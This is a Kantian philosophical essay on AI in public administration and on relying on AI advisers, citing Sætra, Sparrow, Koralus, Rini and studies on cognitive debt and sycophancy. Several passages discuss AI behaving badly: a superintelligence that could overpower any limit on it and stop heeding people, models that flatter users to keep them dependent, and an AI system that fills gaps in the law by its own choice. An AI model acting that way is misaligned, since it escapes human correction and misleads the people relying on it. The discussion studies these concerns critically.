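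Suppliers may also refuse on principle. An AI company might forbid the police to use its system to track peaceful protesters. Its staff, like the clerk asked to write a false confession, may refuse to take part in a wrong. But if no other company could supply the system, its executives could also block a policy that voters had chosen and violated nobody's rights. The government could keep a second supplier, a copy of the system that it may run itself, and enough trained staff to carry on when both fail. This would avoid giving the executives a veto without forcing anyone to work for the government.

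## Whether an AI system's decisions are another's choice

When a company's AI system decides what Cora is entitled to, she can blame the company. Suppose instead that the state owns the system and no company controls it. The system is more accurate than the caseworkers it replaced, and kinder, and it never hurries Cora or makes her feel like a beggar. Parliament was so pleased with the results that it abolished appeals and barred later parliaments from changing the arrangement, which means nobody may now overrule the system.

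Cora's case goes far beyond current practice, though *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance* reports that public authorities already use automated decisions to handle citizens' applications and identify possible sanctions. Kant's innate right protects Cora from being constrained by another's choice. If the system makes no choices, or isn't "another" in his sense, she may have lost nothing that the right protects.

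### What counts as a chooser

In *Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant describes a kind of animal choice that impulse alone determines (6:213). Impulses affect human choice but don't determine it. Unlike a hungry dog, a hungry shopkeeper can leave bread on the shelf because she means to sell it. She has set herself an end and knows that her action can bring it about.

At 6:223 Kant distinguishes persons from things. Others can impute actions to a person but not to a thing. To impute an action to someone is to treat them as its author. Goats are things in this sense, so if Ben's goats eat Ada's beans, any fault is Ben's.

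Kant also says that relations of right exist only between beings who have both rights and duties (6:241). People have no such relation with animals, which have neither, or with God, who has only rights. An AI system that could command everyone, and that nobody could hold to any duty, would be uncomfortably like God in this scheme. Kant set God aside because nobody can meet God in experience. That reason doesn't apply to the system, which Cora deals with every month.

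These conditions don't require a biological body or birth, so they don't exclude machines by definition. Whether a machine could meet them depends partly on how strictly we read them. Kant thinks people know they are free only because they are aware of having duties. Awareness of duty is a poor test of freedom for a system trained on human writing, because the system could talk fluently about its duties whether or not it was aware of any.

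Guyer's reading, on which right requires only the ability to set and pursue ends, is easier to apply. But it isn't clear that AI systems set their own ends. Wright (2023) explains in *Humanity Compatible* that an AI system is called autonomous because it learns for itself how to act, although people program its objectives. People also get many of their ends from parents and teachers, but they can give those ends up. It is hard to tell from outside whether a system has given up an objective or has only found a new way to pursue it.

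### Tools and weather

If the system is a thing, it can't wrong Cora, just as hail can't wrong Ada. Hail may leave Ada with nothing to sell, but it doesn't put her beans to a use she hasn't chosen. A person can still use a thing as a means, though. If Ben trains a dog to drive Ada off a public path, Ben has driven her off it.

On this view, we should look for the people whose choices shaped the system. Members of parliament chose its purpose, and engineers chose how to train it. *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) describes the worry that complex machines create an "accountability gap" because their makers can't foresee what the machines will do. Kant's theory has room for such cases, because it recognises unintended wrongs for which someone is still answerable. He calls such a wrong a fault (6:224), and keeping goats next to an unfenced bean field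 might be an example.

But people can be answerable for a system without controlling it. The engineers can't make this system stop Cora's payments, and they will be dead by the time her grandchildren apply. If nobody controls the system, Cora's family seems to depend on it only as farmers depend on rain.

Rain, though, can affect people without anyone's cooperation. If a village evicts a tenant whenever the weathercock on the church points at his house, he is subject to the neighbours who have decided to follow the weathercock, not to the wind. Similarly, if a bailiff collects money from Cora because the system reports an overpayment, she is subject to the people who have agreed to follow its decisions.

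The comparison with rain works only if machines also move the money and collect the debts, and nobody can refuse. Even then, Cora's position seems different from a farmer's, because the system's decision depends on whether what she did last week counts as looking for work, and rain doesn't depend on a judgment like that.

### A master with no inner life

Since right does not depend on motives, perhaps it should not depend on whether a decision has any inner life behind it either. Suppose a program replaced a landlord's mind overnight and went on treating his tenants exactly as he would have. They would still have to ask permission to keep a dog, and they would still try to guess his mood. If they had a master before the replacement, it would be strange to say that it left them without one.

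Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's republican theory to make a related argument about superintelligence. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if computers got control, they might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Many people who worry about superintelligence therefore want to ensure it is friendly. Sparrow thinks friendliness isn't enough, because a friendly superintelligence would still have power over us, as a kind owner does over a pet.

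For Pettit, power over people is compatible with their freedom only if they can contest its use and stop it when they aren't convinced. But people who worry about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power. Humans would then have reason to pander to it, much as dogs and cats try to please the people who feed them. Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might produce it.

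Sparrow considers whether a friendly AI could act only as an executive, asking people what they wanted and then bringing it about. This wouldn't make people free if the AI could stop listening. It would have to be unable to act against their interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence and is unsure whether a system with that limit would be an agent.

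A Kantian would not be satisfied with this limit. A machine that could never act against Cora's interests might still choose her job and invest her savings without asking her, and it would then be using her means for ends she hadn't set. But a Kantian needn't agree that a superintelligence is our master merely because it could overpower us. If it is a person and leaves everyone alone, we are in a state of nature with it because no court has authority over both it and us, which is a serious problem but not slavery.

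Republicans already say that organisations can dominate people, so they can't easily reply that machines are the wrong kind of thing to do so. But many things with purposes affect what people do without dominating them. A cat that wants breakfast can get its owner out of bed at five in the morning, but he isn't its slave, because neither the cat nor anyone acting on its behalf claims a right to direct him.

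The landlord's tenants are in a different position because the courts would still evict them at his word. He has a legal claim to direct them even if he has no such claim in mind. Cora's system may likewise have only the authority that other people give it. If it could claim authority for itself, and understand that the claim might be mistaken, it would come close to being a person on Kant's definition. It would then have no more natural authority over Cora than Ben has. So the system's inner life matters because it determines whether she should direct her complaint at the system or at the people who put it in charge.

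### Nobody's will and everybody's will

Suppose the system expresses nobody's will. Cordelli thinks republicans then lose their argument for democracy, because people can live without domination under rules made by a robot that isn't an agent. But Kantians also require an omnilateral will, and removing every private master doesn't create one. If a machine that neither Ada nor Ben had authorised announced that the row of poplars was their boundary, its announcement would bind Ben no more than Ada's would.

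*Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* (Dorfman and Harel, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion. Dorfman and Harel think a decision can be made in the citizens' name only if citizens can openly discuss and debate it. The decision must therefore be transparent, and citizens must be able to take part in it and challenge it. Algorithms often fail to meet these conditions, so the more a state uses them, the less its decisions are its citizens' own. Dorfman and Harel think the cause is structural and not a temporary weakness of the technology.

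This is hard to accept for all of their conditions. Cora can't challenge the system because parliament abolished appeals, and parliament could also have abolished appeals against decisions by human caseworkers. Citizens can also help design algorithms. Sætra cites WeBuildAI, a project that did this for a service transporting donated food. The service became more efficient, and people thought its results were fairer.

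Lack of transparency is more likely to be a structural problem. A large trained model contains billions of numbers, and the reasons it writes out may not be what produced its decision. Officials also give reasons that aren't their real ones, but their colleagues know from experience what the real ones usually are.

*The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (Frost, 2024) argues that using machine learning would make officials' decisions less public even if engineers removed bias and opacity. Like Dorfman and Harel, Frost thinks officials' decisions are public partly because officials form a community of practice. Their exchanges with each other and with elected politicians help them follow the public's varied view of its own interests, as does practical knowledge that nobody has fully written down. Machine learning relies on a different kind of knowledge.

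This is true of a good office, but a caseworker with two hundred files might not discuss any of them. AI systems can also now work in teams and consult people. If they learned to do this well, the main remaining difference would be that officials are citizens too, who live under the law they apply and can resign if they object to it.

### Authorising an algorithm

A statute isn't an agent either, but it expresses the will of the legislature that enacted it. Parliament could enact a simple program in the same way. If the law gives every adult without an income a fixed sum each week, a program that works out the payments does only what a clerk with a table of rates would do. Citizens can read the rule, argue about it and repeal it.

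Cora's system is different because parliament couldn't have written down the rule it follows. No member knew what the system would count as looking for work in cases that hadn't come up yet. Voting for it was therefore more like appointing a judge than passing a statute.

Jebari and Hultin Rosenberg (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy*, set out a theory that suggests some conditions for such an appointment. On this theory, an official's decision is legitimate only if it serves the lawmaker's ends and rests on reasons that fit those ends and that the public can access. Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, finds similar assumptions in public law, where decision-makers are expected to understand complicated legal texts, respond to changing circumstances and give clear reasons. Understanding legal texts was much harder for the algorithms of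 2019 than it is for current AI systems, which can read a statute and discuss how it applies.

If Cora's system always gave good reasons, and they were its real ones, it would do better than many caseworkers and than juries, which usually give no reasons. A Kantian could accept that citizens may authorise such a system, as long as they keep the power to correct and replace it. Somebody has to make the final decision in each case, and nobody can appeal against a supreme court's decisions either. But a legislature can change the law that the court applies, and its judges eventually retire.

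Citizens can't authorise a system that nobody may ever overrule. Parliament had authority to make law only because citizens could elect different members and change the law. By forbidding anyone to overrule the system, parliament tried to give it more authority than parliament itself had. The same objection would apply if parliament had given the job to a family of hereditary caseworkers, so it isn't specific to machines.

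### The magical decision box

Sætra defends rule by AI with a thought experiment about a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. A society gives the box its goals, and the box returns policies. Rigorous tests show that these are much better than human experts' policies, although nobody can find out how the box works. Sætra argues that politics should first settle a society's fundamental values, and that the society should then carry out the policies that serve those values best. On this view, AI should have the power to find and carry out such policies in fields where it does this better than people.

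Sætra considers several objections to rule by AI. One is that people need to take part in politics. Sætra replies that few people take much part now, and that more might join in if they only had to debate values. Another objection is that nobody could follow the AI's reasoning. Sætra replies that politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they don't understand. Sætra also argues that AI rule might make people more equal than any democracy does, since everyone could debate the values and no person would make the policies.

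This last point is awkward for Kantians who defend democracy by appealing to equality. Unlike a king's rule, the box's rule puts no person above another. Sætra concludes that if people hadn't made the box, no particular group would have reason to object to its rule. That may be true of groups competing for power, but Ada can still object that neither she nor Ben makes the laws they live under, even if he has no more power than she does.

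Sætra would reply that Ada and Ben still choose the values. But people with the same values can disagree about what follows from them, as Ada and Ben do about the ditch and the poplars. Citizens may all agree that nobody should starve and that people who can work should, and still disagree about whether a mother who refuses a night shift is looking for work. If the box decides this, it is making law. Sætra accepts that technical questions are also political.

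Sætra requires human oversight of AI systems that people have made, a way to intervene or scale back their use, and political control over society's direction. Cora's system can't meet these conditions, so Sætra and the Kantians should both reject it. They disagree mainly about whether a perfect box would still need human control.

People who value democracy only for its results have little reason to reject an AI system that governs perfectly. In *Political Decision-Making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater makes this point about lottocracy, in which citizens chosen by lot make the laws. If its advantage is that it governs well and responds to public opinion, AI might do both better. Slater thinks both systems lack something important. A Kantian can distinguish them, because lawmakers chosen by lot are still citizens who must obey their own laws. The University of Oslo reports Sætra's view that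 people who care about human involvement in politics may need stronger defences of it. Kant's theory provides a defence that doesn't depend on results.

### Whether kind administration is paternal

If the system pays Cora what the law gives her and leaves her to spend it, it isn't a paternal government in Kant's sense, even if it speaks to her gently. But suppose it pays her more if she moves to her sister's town, because it finds that people like her are happier near their relatives, or holds back some of her money each month because she'll be glad of it in December. It may be right in both cases, but it is treating her as the prince treated the tired shopkeeper.

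An AI system can also change the rules by making kind exceptions. Suppose Cora misses a deadline because her child is ill, and the system excuses her. A good caseworker might do the same, and if the law allows such exceptions, there is no problem. If it doesn't, the system has changed what people are entitled to. Kant also called an executive that makes its own laws despotic. A system that permanently decides how to fill every gap in the law is like such an executive, even if it never takes anyone's happiness into account.

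If the system is only a thing, it can't be a despot or a father, and the charge of paternalism applies to the parliament that set it up. Its members decided that later citizens would be better off without any say over public support. Even if most of those citizens agreed, Kant's argument against fixing religious doctrines permanently would apply too, since later citizens have just as much reason to want to correct mistakes about who deserves support.

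### Machines that respect right

Wright (2022), in *Rightful Machines*, argues that engineers should make machines respect right before they try to make them ethical. Duties of right don't require any particular motive, so engineers wouldn't have to decide whether a machine could ever act from duty. If machines became autonomous in Kant's sense, forcing them to be ethical would violate their freedom, but making them respect other people's rights might not.

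Wright criticises the Moral Machine Experiment, which asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes failed. Most preferred to spare the young over the old, the fit over the overweight, and people of higher status over those of lower status. A car that acted on these preferences would not treat people as equals. Wright also fears that machines built to follow popular ethical ideals would manage people's lives paternalistically. A benefits system that respected right would pay Cora what she was owed and leave her to decide whether to live near her sister.

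Wright thinks duties of right should also be easier to build into machines, because the law specifies them precisely. That is plausible for a contract to deliver ten sacks of flour, but less so for a duty to look for work.

Laws can also conflict. In one of Wright's examples, a local authority requires drivers to stop at stop signs and forbids them to stop in front of military bases. Somebody then puts up a stop sign in front of a base. Wright argues that nobody may rightfully enforce either duty until a public authority has resolved the conflict. A machine should therefore be able to represent such a conflict without treating both duties as binding.

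Suppose one regulation requires Cora to attend an interview on Tuesday, and another requires her to stay at home with her sick child. An AI system that chose the kinder rule would be making law. If it respected right, it would refer the conflict to a court or legislature, but this would help only if the court or legislature had the power to overrule the system.

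## Letting AI systems do one's thinking

Unlike Cora, who can't choose whether a machine decides her claim, Ada can choose how much of her thinking she leaves to one. Suppose she begins by asking an AI model when to plant her beans. Its advice is good, so she also asks it how to vote and whether to forgive Ben for what his goats did. After a year she does whatever it suggests and no longer asks why, though nobody has forced her or lied to her.

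Kant describes this condition in "What is Enlightenment?" (8:35–42). He calls it *Unmündigkeit* (translated as immaturity, minority or tutelage), the legal status of a child who needs a guardian, and defines it as the inability to use your own understanding without direction from someone else. It is self-incurred if you have enough understanding but lack the resolution and courage to use it, so a toddler is not at fault for being immature. Enlightenment is a person's way out of self-incurred immaturity. It doesn't require much knowledge, so a professor who only repeats his teachers may need it more than a farmer who has never opened a book.

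Kant blames laziness and cowardice for people's failure to think for themselves. If I rely on a book for my understanding, a pastor for my conscience and a doctor for my diet, I needn't make any effort. "I need not think, if only I can pay," he writes. Other people gladly become guardians. In Kant's image, they keep their charges in a walking cart, a wheeled frame for toddlers learning to walk, and warn them of the danger of walking alone. Kant thinks the danger is small, since people would learn after a few falls, but a fall or two usually scares them off trying again.

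### Whose fault it is

Freyenhagen (2026) asks in *Enlightening* whether Kant sticks to his claim that immaturity is self-incurred. Kant says that guardians make people dumb and plant prejudices in them. He even says that an individual really can't use his own understanding for the time being, because nobody ever let him try. If so, it seems unfair to call that individual lazy.

The best answer is probably to separate how people become immature from why they remain so. Someone brought up by guardians isn't to blame for lacking practice in thinking for himself, but he may be to blame for never starting once he is free to. Freyenhagen points out that this doesn't quite fit Kant's definition, under which escaping immaturity that others imposed wouldn't count as enlightenment. Kant could widen the definition without losing much.

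This answer fits Ada, who ran her farm for years before she had an AI model. It fits less well for someone who has asked a chatbot about everything since the age of six. It also fits badly for the women of Kant's time. Kant says they all thought it dangerous to become mature, but many were under a husband's legal guardianship.

### Why a public may free itself

Kant thinks very few individuals escape their immaturity by their own efforts, because most have grown fond of it and are so used to following formulas that they would be unsteady without them. But he thinks a whole public will almost inevitably enlighten itself if it has the freedom to. Among so many people, a few will think for themselves, including some of the guardians. If they can publish, others can read them and argue back.

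Kant wants people to be free to make public use of their reason, by which he means writing as a scholar for the whole reading world. Private use is the use someone makes of their reason in a post they hold, and a government may restrict it tightly. Kant calls it private because an official speaks for an employer and not for himself. An officer must obey an order while on duty, but he may later publish criticism of it. A clergyman must teach his congregation the church's creed, though he may criticise it in print, and he must resign if he comes to think it contradicts religion itself.

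This kind of progress is slow. Kant says a revolution can remove a despot, but new prejudices will then control the unthinking majority as effectively as the old ones did. The public may even force guardians who change their minds to keep to what they taught it.

Kant's contemporary Johann Georg Hamann complained that Kant was setting himself up as another guardian. Freyenhagen develops a related paradox. If someone directs you to think for yourself, you are still following directions, but if you manage it alone, you must already have been able to think for yourself. The paradox seems less serious than it sounds, because people can help a child learn to walk by taking away the walking cart and letting the child watch them, without deciding where the child goes.

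### A fault that nobody may correct by force

Ada's adviser has taken nothing that belongs to her. She still decides what to do with her field and her vote, even if she always decides to follow its advice. So nobody has violated her innate right. A government that banned chatbots to make her think for herself would be treating her as a child. If she has done something wrong, that is a matter for ethics.

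The relevant duty is one Ada owes to herself. Kant holds that people must respect and develop their own rational capacities, which is partly why he condemns drinking oneself into a stupor. In *Thinking for Yourself*, Lanzing, Nys and Smits apply this duty to people who ask AI whom to vote for, which causes to support or what to look for in a partner. They accept that such habits may have bad effects, but they object mainly to people disrespecting their own reason. On this view, Ada may be at fault even if all the advice she gets is excellent. They also accept that AI can help people develop their abilities, so the duty doesn't count against every use of it.

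In one sentence of his essay, Kant seems to make this more than an ethical matter. He says that a person may put off enlightenment for a while, but that renouncing it, even only for oneself, violates "the sacred right of humanity". This resembles his later duty of rightful honour. Nobody may force Ada to fulfil that duty, but if she signed a contract to believe whatever a company told her for the rest of her life, no court should enforce it.

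It is harder to say how much thinking the duty requires. Aylsworth and Castro argued in 2024 that students shouldn't have ChatGPT write their humanities papers, because they have a duty to cultivate their capacities. In *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use* (2026), Sticker prefers to apply Kant's ban on treating other people as mere means, since AI may threaten the position of workers. According to Aylsworth and Castro's *Using AI, Using Humanity* (2026), Sticker also objects that their 2024 argument would oblige every student to specialise in the humanities.

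That last objection doesn't seem to defeat the argument. Kant leaves people latitude over which abilities to develop, so a student may choose chemistry over philosophy, but one who has chosen philosophy has less of an excuse for handing in an essay written by a machine. Sticker's concern about workers can be correct even if students also owe something to themselves.

### When the adviser does wrong

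An adviser can turn Ada's fault into a wrong against her, most obviously by depriving her of something through a lie. In *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy*, Kant says that a liar must answer in a civil court for the lie's consequences, even those nobody could have foreseen. If a company uses its model to tell Ada falsely that a rival's seed is diseased, and she buys worse seed as a result, the company owes her for the crop she loses.

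*The Duty of Veracity* (Wright 2019) argues for a stricter rule about expert knowledge. People can't exercise their freedom robustly, or give informed consent, unless they can reasonably trust some expert sources. Lies that would destroy this trust therefore threaten everyone's freedom, including that of people who never hear them. This helps explain why a medical chatbot should meet a higher standard than a miller who boasts about his flour. People can check the flour by baking a loaf, but they can't easily test a diagnosis.

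The maker of a model is lying if it advertises the model as reliable on doses while knowing that the model isn't. The model itself may not be lying in any sense when it gives a wrong dose, and an honest mistake isn't a lie.

Manipulation is a harder case. Sangiovanni counts inducing weakness of will among the ways people get others to serve their interests, and an app does something like this if it sends Ada a tempting message whenever she tries to log off. Wilson writes in *Norms of Truthfulness and Non-Deception in Kantian Ethics* that the usual Kantian account treats deception as interference with another person's agency. Wilson proposes starting instead from Kant's discussion of self-deception and from respect for people's capacity for inner freedom. This describes flattery well, because a flatterer helps Ada deceive herself, as she might otherwise do by making excuses. But inner freedom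 belongs to ethics, so a court would need a further ground for acting, such as that Ada agreed to let the company advise her and it secretly used her trust for something else.

Closing off other sources is a clearer wrong. A government that made everyone use one approved chatbot and blocked the rest would stop people from hearing one another, and so would a company that hacked its critics' websites. A company that merely fails to recommend its competitors doesn't block anyone's access to them.

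### Whether AI advisers are guardians

In a December 2025 newspaper essay that Currier quotes, Joseph de Weck distinguishes an app that picks a route from an AI that silently guides what people think and do. He worries that people are giving up the courage to think for themselves. Jacobin's *Movements Need the Critical Thinking That AI Destroys* (2026) similarly warns that users are letting AI form their judgments for them. A chatbot can fill the roles of the book, the pastor and the doctor in Kant's essay all at once, often for free, and a company that earns more the longer people talk to its chatbot has a reason to keep them dependent.

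But it isn't immature to use a reliable source. Nobody can check every map or drug, and someone who tried would have little time left to think about anything else. *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps* (Rini, 2023) discusses the sociologist Émile Durkheim's view that people can freely carry out an order they don't understand if they understand why they should follow it. Ada can say why she trusts the model about beans. Its dates have worked before, and she would notice if the crop failed.

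This defence doesn't cover everything she asks the model. She can't learn from a harvest whether she was right to forgive Ben, and if she forgives him only because of a model's advice, it is doubtful that she has forgiven him. The model may predict the effects of a tax far better than Ada can, but if most citizens simply vote as it suggests, they are hardly making the law together, even though every ballot is valid.

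### Advisers that ask questions

The design of an AI adviser may matter more than whether people use one. In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025) thinks people face a dilemma. Without AI, they may be unable to cope with the number of decisions modern life requires, but with it they may drift into "autocomplete for life", a phrase he borrows. The dilemma becomes more pressing as agents start to act through their users' accounts as well as advise them.

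Koralus mainly criticises nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any option. For example, an employer nudges its staff if it enrols them in a pension unless they opt out. Everyone at the firm can see that default and complain about it together. If an AI system nudged each person differently, they would have no shared experience to complain about. Koralus also worries that people who make all their decisions through a system with a fixed picture of the world will learn less from the world itself. Both points count against Kant's hope that a public will enlighten itself, because he was relying on people to compare what they had found out.

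Koralus would rather have AI work like a good philosophy tutor. Suppose a student thinks that knowledge is justified true belief. The tutor asks about someone who looks at a stopped watch that happens to show the right time. Most people decide that this person doesn't know the time, and so give up the definition. The new view is the student's own, even though the tutor's question prompted it. Koralus says such questions help people towards "erotetic equilibrium", in which their judgments would survive any further relevant questions they might consider.

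He contrasts this with a food delivery app. A customer in a hurry is about to order fish and vegetables, which he would also choose after more thought. Then a banner shows him what is popular nearby, and he orders that instead for fear of missing out. The banner and the tutor both draw attention to something, but the customer wouldn't stand by his choice on reflection.

An adviser built this way might ask Ada how she would want Ben to treat her if her own goats had got loose. This also helps with Freyenhagen's paradox, since a question can prompt someone to think without deciding their conclusion for them.

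But questions can also steer people. If the model asked only about Ben's past offences, Ada would reach the intended answer and believe it was hers. Koralus accepts that a tutor's views affect which questions it asks, so he wants users to own their systems, keep their deliberations private and be able to choose among competing products. These are good safeguards against a company, but not against Ada's own laziness. Many people who are free to choose between a tutor and a machine that just answers will pick the machine.

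### Advisers that do as they are told

Rini sees almost the opposite danger. Unlike Kant's guardians, who give orders, chatbots follow them, and Rini thinks people may damage themselves by getting used to being obeyed.

The argument draws on the psychologist Jean Piaget, who watched Swiss boys playing marbles. Boys who helped make the rules followed them more reliably than younger ones who thought a higher authority had set them. Piaget concluded that people learn to govern themselves only by giving reasons to others and listening to theirs. Rini infers that giving orders also weakens the person who gives them, because someone who never has to explain a whim has no occasion to examine it. Parents of small children are also tempted to give orders without explaining them, but children grow up and start to argue.

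Rini's remedy is to treat chatbots, at least sometimes, as if they were autonomous, while assuming they have no minds. Ada should ask for the model's opinion, invite it to disagree and make it defend what it says. If she suspects its maker is using it to manipulate her, she should question it as she would a car salesman.

Piaget's observations only weakly support this. They were about children learning rules, and adults have long given orders to dogs without obviously losing self-control. The advice may still be good, simply because people who hear only agreement don't find out when they are wrong.

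### What the experiments measured

Researchers have found it easier to measure memory and speed than judgment. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The study popularised the term "cognitive debt", which Jacobin uses as evidence that AI harms thinking. But people find it hard to quote sentences they didn't compose, and the ChatGPT users might still have been able to judge whether their essays were any good.

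Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, came closer to testing judgment. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a code library they didn't know, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. The programmers with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. On a quiz afterwards they averaged 50 per cent, against 67 per cent for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to check an adviser's work. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who had it write the code. This fits Koralus's view, but the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

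The most direct evidence about judgment concerns flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. In one of its two experiments, which had 1,604 participants in total, people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering model or a less flattering one. Those who talked to the flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

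Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, says that people should always ask what would have happened otherwise. That is a fair question here because Ada's friends might also take her side against Ben. The experiment compared two kinds of AI, so it is better evidence about how to build an adviser than about whether to have one. AI can also improve people's judgment by arguing with them. Koralus cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

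Cheng's participants liked the adviser that made them worse at judging their own quarrels, much as Kant's immature people like their walking cart. If Ada knowingly picks a model that always agrees with her, she is at fault. But a company deceives her if it trains its model to flatter her to keep her coming back, and sells the result as honest advice.
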